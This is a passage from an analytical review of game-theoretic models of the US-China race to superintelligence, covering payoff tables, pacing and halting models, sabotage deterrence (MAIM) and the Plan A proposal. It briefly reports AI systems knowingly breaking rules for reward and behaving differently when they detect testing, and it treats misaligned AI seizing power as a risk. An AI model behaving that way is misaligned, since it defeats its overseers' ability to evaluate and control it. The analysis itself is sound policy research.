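Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that make a race attractive also imply that it is very dangerous. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of racing such as Aschenbrenner. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if both assumptions are true, without defending either, and find three dangers that a country would have to survive to win the race.

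The earliest danger is war. If China expected an American superintelligence project to eliminate its nuclear deterrent, it would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack and find a problem with each. China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. China might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

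This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he wanted America to build a "healthy lead" and use part of it to make superintelligence safe. On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a lead large enough for that is also large enough to provoke an attack. America would also have to stop its rival from stealing the research to keep its lead, but doing so would give the rival more reason to use force. As the last section noted, though, it is doubtful that either government would attack the other over AI.

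A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. An AI able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. Gaining such a military advantage would probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could match or disrupt slower progress. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a race draws people and computing power away from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, claiming only that it is more likely, and worse, if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing believe.

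The last danger is that success would make a coup much easier, because whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. This argument carries less weight in Beijing, although party leaders might well fear giving such power to a single company or faction.

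The argument works best against people who hold the strong view of decisive advantage. A government that wants faster growth and better weapons, but doubts that any country will dominate the others, can accept the whole argument and keep developing AI. Katzke and Futerman largely concede this. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because AI's military and civilian uses are almost indistinguishable, and they limit their proposal to superintelligence.

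### Four steps from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing and revise them one at a time. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

| Step | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view of the race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
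| After counting the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they see five routes to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI might seize power. People who control obedient AI might misuse it. A country that feared defeat might start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions might add up until society could no longer recover. Competitive pressure might lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems until they could not take it back.

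Advocates of racing often reply that technical research will make AI safe, and that this research advances fastest when researchers can study the newest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that solving alignment would remove only the danger of misaligned AI seizing power. The other dangers also call for laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time however good the models are. They add that racing weakens safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if a developer would lose too much by stopping when it finds one.

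They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not be enough to dominate. If AI improves gradually, the leader might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival could prevent that through theft or sabotage. They put AI companies' security in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the most capable states. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could open a much larger gap, but it would also raise the chance that no government controlled the result.

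At this point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. Racing now has the same payoff as restraint if the rival restrains, and a higher one if the rival races, so restraint does equally well only if a government is certain that its rival will also restrain. The game becomes a Stag Hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation would reduce the dangers and might lower the risk of war. A pessimist could object that this counts the benefits of cooperation before anyone has shown that it would work.

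A shorter argument avoids this objection. Most of the five dangers also threaten a country that races alone, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count them only against mutual racing. If the dangers by themselves lowered the payoff for racing alone below 3, the game would be a Stag Hunt without any bonus for cooperation. This happens in the worked example once p exceeds one third.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

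*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* holds the chance of catastrophe fixed and calculates how bad the catastrophe must seem before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution and can still get to superintelligence first, but it is less likely to do so if the other races.

A country gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing. C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing safely. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. The 15% is a judgement informed by surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance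 to outcomes such as extinction or permanent loss of control.

A country prefers pausing to racing against a paused rival when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1.

Here r is the 15% risk, L is the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The smaller σ is, the more a racing country gains in speed over a paused one.

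If two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. A mutual pause is then stable if both governments think the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. This ratio is C. If C is above about 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between those values, the game is a Stag Hunt. Either a σ of 0.2 or a W of 0.7 would reduce the lower threshold to about 0.8.

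A gap between the countries makes a pause harder to sustain. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the follower races and the leader still prefers to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* calls this outcome "Subversion". So if the United States has a clear lead, a stable pause depends mainly on how seriously the Chinese government takes the danger.

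The paper argues that people increasingly see the danger as serious:

- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that has since called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, published a letter asking for a six-month pause. It attracted over 30,000 signatures.
- In a YouGov poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.
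- In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. A month later 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England.
- By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.
- In polling that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

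This is good evidence of public concern, but much weaker evidence that either government's estimate of C has risen. The polls asked different questions, so they do not measure a trend, and the figures on public opinion provide little evidence about China. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites another poll in which 53% thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. Most of the government actions date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in showing that a moratorium is feasible. These limitations do not affect the thresholds, which readers can check.

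### A Stag Hunt can still end in a race

Even if the danger is large enough to make AI development a Stag Hunt, in which each country prefers restraint if the other also holds back, mutual racing remains an equilibrium because each does better to race if it expects the other to. A government therefore needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that mutual racing is also an equilibrium in a model of a negotiated pause, even though both countries would gain from keeping to the pause.

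How confident a state must be that its rival will restrain itself depends on the payoffs. In the worked example's Stag Hunt, with p at 0.4 and q at 0.5, restraint makes sense only if the rival is at least 67% likely to restrain itself. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, that threshold is about 33%. Katzke and Futerman use 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone, which lowers it to about 11%. All three sets of numbers are illustrative, so none of them measures how confident Washington or Beijing would need to be.

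Katzke and Futerman reply that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other is restraining. If a race would be a disaster, even very imperfect inspections could support an agreement. They put little faith in promises, because no realistic penalty for breaking one could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Inspection doesn't change the payoffs, but it gives each side a reason to believe that the other is restraining. They think the main obstacle is a lack of political will. That seems too optimistic, since it depends on a race being as disastrous as they think and on both governments knowing it.

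Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a government's own conduct affects what its rival does. If the United States races because it expects China to, it could convince Beijing that it must race too, making the forecast come true. A one-shot payoff table cannot capture this because both players choose at the same time, while in reality each government watches the other for years before anyone builds superintelligence.

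### When governments disagree about the danger

In Abraham and colleagues' model, one government's low estimate of the danger was enough to prevent mutual restraint. The same happens in the worked example if one government accepts the low figures for p and q and the other accepts the middle ones.

Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem called the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors judge a risk separately and any of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. That actor may also be a faction within a government. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* points out that an American administration must also consider the next election, and what helps it win may not serve the country in the long run.

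A blog essay, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), explains why such disagreements might last. Overfishing visibly depletes fish stocks, and the reward for cheating shrinks with the catch. A lead in AI doesn't run out this way, and a rival's safety failures are mostly invisible. The essay concludes that AGI is likely to remain a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the race will continue as long as leaders believe in the prize. But it accepts the opposing view's main point, that if racing makes a country likely to lose control of what it builds, the prize is much smaller than it looks and the game moves towards a Stag Hunt.

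Its proposed remedy is evidence, especially demonstrations that powerful models fail in ways their operators did not intend. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that have already knowingly broken rules to get a reward. But they also report that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can. A government that wanted to believe in a low p could therefore still cite reassuring tests.

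### If defeat is as frightening as catastrophe

A government may not care much whether a rival or a machine destroys it. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. But the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the American atomic bomb, took the opposite view of the possibility that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. He said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance.

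Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state races despite the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about survival prefers the 10% risk. They argue that this choice depends on what the government expects China to do. If an agreement reduced the 20% to below 10%, the same government, with the same fear of defeat, would do better to hold back.

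The worked example gives a similar result. If defeat is worth −1, the same as catastrophe, a country that restrains while its rival races gets −1 for certain. Racing is then the best reply to racing unless catastrophe is certain, so no realistic level of danger makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. But racing against a restrained rival is still a mistake once p exceeds one third, because a country that doesn't expect its rival to race needn't fear defeat. The game is still a Stag Hunt, but restraint requires more trust. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.5, the confidence a country needs that its rival will restrain rises from 67% to 79%.

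Timing may matter more than the ranking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a prospective one. It models each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both countries, so this conclusion is almost automatic. The model may still describe quite well how officials think when they see a rival's progress every month and have never seen a loss of control.

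### If AI becomes safer

Progress in safety can undermine restraint. Suppose p is 0.4 and q is 0.5, and both governments show restraint and get 1 each. Researchers then discover a better way to control AI, which cuts p to 0.1 and q to 0.2. A government that races alone would now get 1.7, so both race and get only 0.6 each, which is worse than before the discovery. If they had already been racing, the discovery would have raised each country's payoff from 0 to 0.6. With these values, mutual racing is as good as mutual restraint only if the danger disappears.

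The five dangers listed by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a partial answer. A breakthrough in alignment would still leave misuse, preventive war, accumulating disruption and the gradual handover of power, so p might not fall very far. But leaders who worry mainly about misaligned AI might believe the problem was solved, and whether they race depends on what they believe. Faster progress in safety can also favour pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model where developers can advance as safety catches up.

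Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment even without an agreement, because no country gains when its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing reduces the damage if a race is already under way, and it signals that the country that shares would rather not race. In the worked example, however, it could also tempt two governments that had been holding back to start racing, so there is a case for combining it with agreed limits on development.

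## The view that restraint depends on risk, safety progress and openness

One-shot payoff tables leave out time, but governments can change course as they watch each other, and safety research advances in the meantime. Economists have therefore built models in which the players move over time. With these, they can study how fast safety research must advance for waiting to be worthwhile, or how long one side can hide a breach before an agreement collapses. Most of the models below address agreed pacing, and one addresses a permanent halt.

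### Earlier models of the race

The first well-known model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is a one-shot game in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins, so a team can win by being more capable or by choosing less safety. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

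They found that more information about capabilities can raise the danger. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. When teams are less hostile, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. If a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when both teams know both capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own.

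*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. The larger effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When luck matters a lot, a state gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger.

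In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race over time, in which two states decide in every period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. They find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind gives up, while one that has drawn level can take some care. The race is dangerous when a hostile state is behind but still has a fair chance of winning if it gambles. This result is a reason to doubt a policy of keeping China only slightly behind.

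### Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing

The fullest treatment of pacing is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Fudenberg and Koh wrote in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing. It models two profit-seeking firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". Applying the results to governments means replacing profit with whatever a government gains from AI, such as economic growth or military strength.

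The model has four parts:

- At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds.
- A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of alignment research, or for how well institutions have prepared.
- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk may grow with the distance past the threshold.
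- A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then move along with it at speed g. If they are slightly past the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far past it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it do so. After that, they pace together.

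### What pacing and racing are worth

The comparison is simplest if the risk is a constant λ anywhere past the threshold. Suppose both firms start level on the threshold with profits of 1 a year, and discount future profits at rate r. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. Pacing for ever is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. Racing for ever is worth

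1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), where λ is the yearly risk and the right-hand side is the yearly growth that the firms give up by pacing.

Suppose, for illustration, that α − β is 0.1, g is 0.5 and r is 0.15. Pacing is then worth 10, and the cutoff for λ is 0.05. If λ is 0.02, a risk of about 2% a year, racing is worth 14.3 and both firms prefer it. Both prefer pacing if λ is 0.10, because racing is then worth 6.7.

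Delay makes firms less willing to pause, because in this model AI that is already past the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. With λ at 0.10, two evenly matched firms prefer to wait for safety to catch up only if their lead over it is less than about 1.6 years of racing. Closing a lead of that size would take safety about 3.2 years, and the firms would forgo growth and risk disaster throughout. If the lead is larger, they keep racing, although both would have done better to pace from the start.

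### Which outcomes are stable

The comparison so far shows which outcome is better for both firms, but not whether either firm would stick to it. To find which outcomes are stable, Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that depend only on the current position and that neither firm could do better by abandoning, whatever that position is. They find two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable but permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but racing is not.

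The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison. A firm that starts on the threshold and races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so it won't accept pacing if pacing is worth less. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15.

| Risk past the threshold (λ) | Both pace | Both race | What is stable |
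|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

Suppose each firm in the middle row had to commit at the start to pacing for ever or racing for ever. With λ at 0.10, a firm that raced while its rival paced would get 20, and the rival would get 3.3. Since mutual pacing is worth 10 and mutual racing 6.7, this one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both firms would race. When the firms can watch and respond to each other, pacing becomes stable too, because a firm that breaks away soon has a racing rival. In a more general version of the model, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race for ever after any breach. Above the upper cutoff, a lone racer no longer gains, and the one-shot game would be a Stag Hunt.

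Racing is also stable in the middle row, so expectations still matter. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm has a small lead on the threshold and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it gets a short period of safety, but its payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396. That loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. Neither firm can secure the better outcome just by slowing down first.

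Profit-seeking firms may also settle on an arrangement riskier than pacing. With the numbers in the middle row, the firms can sustain a stable arrangement in which they take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both expect higher profits than under pacing. This is possible because the firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Governments have more reason than firms to count those losses, so the model may be too pessimistic about Washington and Beijing in this respect.

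### Faster safety progress

In this model, faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by waiting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, and racing would be unstable at a risk of 0.10. If g falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.08 and 0.24, and racing and pacing are both stable at a risk of 0.10.

Safety research can encourage either restraint or racing, depending on what it achieves. In the last section's worked example, a better way to control AI made racing less dangerous, and two governments that had been holding back started to race. That corresponds to a lower λ here, which favours racing in this model too. A higher g favours restraint because it lets a careful developer advance faster without danger, while racing stays as dangerous as before.

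Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can make disaster more likely. In one of their numerical examples, the two states are only moderately hostile. When the most powerful version of the technology has about an 18% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, the state that is behind holds back. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the race as a whole becomes more likely to end in disaster. Improvements beyond that point reduce the overall danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until these reduce the risk substantially.

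Real research rarely fits just one of these descriptions. A method for detecting deception in a model might let developers safely handle more capable models and also make reckless development a little less dangerous. Overall, it could either increase or reduce racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also take g as given, although governments can pay for safety research. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, lets the speed of safety progress depend on funding. In his model an intermediary arranges for AI developers to share computing power and data, charges them a fee for the extra danger this creates, and spends the money on alignment research. The scheme works only if that research does little to make AI more capable, but Kapelko concedes that much alignment research makes AI both safer and more capable.

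### Hidden progress

Companies usually have more capable models in-house than they have released. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag, and it has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

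Between the two cutoffs, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2 as before, the longest tolerable lag is about 5.8 years when λ is 0.10, but only about one year when λ is 0.06. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable at any lag, because neither side would benefit from racing even if its rival never noticed. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough. Joint racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag.

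Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could do this through outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A similar arrangement between two rival governments would depend on whether they could accept inspection.

The assumption that a capability brings no benefit while hidden is reasonable for a company that sells access to its models. It is less reasonable for a government, because an intelligence agency could use a secret model to break into foreign networks or speed up AI research without ever releasing it. The government would then benefit from the first day, and the tolerable lags would probably be shorter than those in the example.

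### Why openness helps in one model and harms in another

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that information could make a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps to sustain pacing. The teams in Armstrong's model learn how capable their rivals are and then make one final choice. They can't reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one, so they can only use the information to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms learn how fast their rival is developing and can respond.

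History suggests that both openness and secrecy can fuel a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Sputnik showed the United States how advanced its rival was, and that the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme, which launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival raced to match it. But secrecy contributed to the missile gap scare, when the United States feared it had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Openness would have revealed that the Soviet Union was far behind.

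Information about conduct can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies halting instead of pacing. Each of two firms advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. The danger comes only from developing more powerful technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped there. A firm that reaches this ceiling can stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

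If firms take too long to find out that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. In one numerical example, this happens when detection takes more than 15 units of time on average. If detection is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat past the ceiling, but the expected excess shrinks as detection gets faster.

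Faster detection can be harmful when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Two firms might plan to stop on the same date, but each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The faster the news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, so a plan to stop together can collapse. Fast news also makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival soon learns of it and follows. In one example, a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at all at roughly 8%. The plan to stop together works if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.56. If news takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

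These figures come from an example with an extremely high rate of disaster, so they are a poor guide to how fast an inspector in Beijing or Washington would have to work. They do suggest that if trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could make a halt harder to achieve. A plan in which one side moves first and the other follows would then need much better monitoring than it takes to detect a breach eventually.

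A country would also find it hard to show how it is behaving without revealing its capability. An inspector who confirms that a data centre stays within an agreed limit will probably learn how large it is and perhaps what it does. In a highly decisive race, that knowledge could push a country that is narrowly ahead to cut corners. If luck still plays a large part, as it did early in atomic bomb research, Emery-Xu and colleagues' result suggests that openness would do more good than harm. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission.

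### If the rival will race whatever happens

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also models players who move over time, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about danger. A larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone there, because leader and follower suffer it equally and its size doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Kapelko restates the payoffs using V for the value of AGI, π for the chance that it is safe, D for the loss from a disaster and I for the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The difference is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. With invented values of 0.8 for π, 10 for I and 100 for D, leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only once V exceeds 37.5. The "suicide region" described earlier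 lies between those two values. Raising D to 1,000 moves its upper end to 262.5 and leaves its lower end at 12.5.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the follower facing the same danger as the leader, which is true only if somebody will deploy AGI anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* says that it describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, one player's restraint can affect what the other does, and if both slow down, the danger never arises. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether a rival would respond to restraint. Whether the United States or China would do so is a question of fact that can't be settled with either model.

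A study of competition between companies somewhat supports the more hopeful assumption. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper finds that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Convincing them is the hard part, and a government would have to convince a rival that can't take it to court for breaking its commitment.

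### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has only two players, but several companies in each country are competing to build the most capable AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both the total speed and the risk. Beyond a certain number, the firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Two governments could avoid this if they controlled the companies in their countries, but an agreement between them wouldn't solve the problem if they didn't. For a halt, however, Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling still holds with more than two firms if each can immediately see when another stops.

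The model also leaves out domestic politics, which could matter a great deal to a country with a lead. Under the pacing strategy, the leader eventually slows down and waits while the follower races to draw level. For the United States, this would mean letting China catch up before the two countries began to pace together. An American president would have to defend that choice in an election, even if it were optimal in the model. Amodei's condition that democracies should slow down only by the length of their lead shows that even supporters of pacing are reluctant to give the lead up. Chinese leaders who had promised technological strength to their public might find it just as hard to stop racing once China had drawn level.

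The model also assumes that neither side ever attacks the other. A side can respond to cheating only by racing, and it is always able to do so, which might not be true if a lead brought decisive advantage. On the other hand, fear of an attack on its data centres might give a government a reason to keep to the agreed pace even when the threat of a race would not.

Finally, both firms know the size of the risk and the position of the safety threshold. In reality nobody can measure either with much confidence, and the two governments may make very different guesses. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to prevent restraint. If Washington put λ at 0.02 in the worked example, it would race however willing Beijing was to pace. Even if the governments agreed on λ, one might think AI had already passed the threshold while the other thought it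 was still years away. An agreement to pace would then need a shared way of deciding where the threshold is.

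## The view that agreement needs threats or shared benefits

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm whose rival cheats can respond only by racing. Several writers doubt that this would be enough to hold the United States and China to an agreement, and they don't want to rely on a shared fear of catastrophe either. They would instead penalize a country that races alone or give both countries more benefits for holding back. Such a plan works only if a government would still carry out its threat or keep its promise even after one country's lead had grown.

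### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project by covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, at the extreme, physical attack on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider such sabotage relatively easy, so they think the leading powers are already in this position. MAIM would amount to a tacit halt on bids for superintelligence, without a treaty.

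The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at the start, that payoff was 5 and mutual restraint was worth 3. Suppose the rival disables a lone racer's project with probability s, and a state that loses its project gets −1. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 6s, which is less than 3 once s exceeds one third. At s = 0.5 it is worth 2, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The threat also makes restraint safer, because a state that can stop its rival risks less by holding back. In Root's RAND paper, both countries sabotage each other in equilibrium, whereas the hope here is that the ability to sabotage makes sabotage unnecessary.

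A government must also be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose that stopping the rival's project is worth 2 to the country that showed restraint, but attacking the project has a chance h of starting a war worth −10. Attacking is then worth 2 − 12h. If letting the rival win is worth 0, an attack makes sense only when the chance of war is below about 17%. If defeat is as bad as war, an attack makes sense at almost any risk. The threat is therefore most credible when it comes from a government that believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

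It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Although it criticises a different plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles and bombers on their way, and each side knows that the other can see them. With AI, the nearest equivalent would be a divided panel of experts agreeing that a project had become dangerous. A government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

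Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a working deterrent would prevent a race, but object that it threatens military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable. A growing lead could make the leader's project this resistant, since better AI would probably help protect its systems. Before that happened, the follower would have a reason to attack while milder methods still worked.

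### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines a similar threat with a negotiated agreement. The project is a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises the terms of Plan A. Almost all AI chips go into data centres that both countries can inspect. The two governments set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they temporarily pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

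Alexander argues that China would have much the same worries about AI as the United States, and that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. Kokotajlo was more cautious in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously today and expect their position to improve over time. They might want a deal if accidents convinced them of the danger, or if they came to think that America's advantage in computing power would keep them behind. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting one, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

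The proposed threat is called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build its new data centres so that the other could disable them. The chips might need regular authorisation codes from the rival country, for example, or the data centres might stand in a third country within the rival's reach. Kokotajlo wants this to be possible without missiles landing near either country's cities. He also wants it to be very expensive for the country that does it, so that governments would use ordinary diplomatic pressure for lesser disputes, such as those over tariffs.

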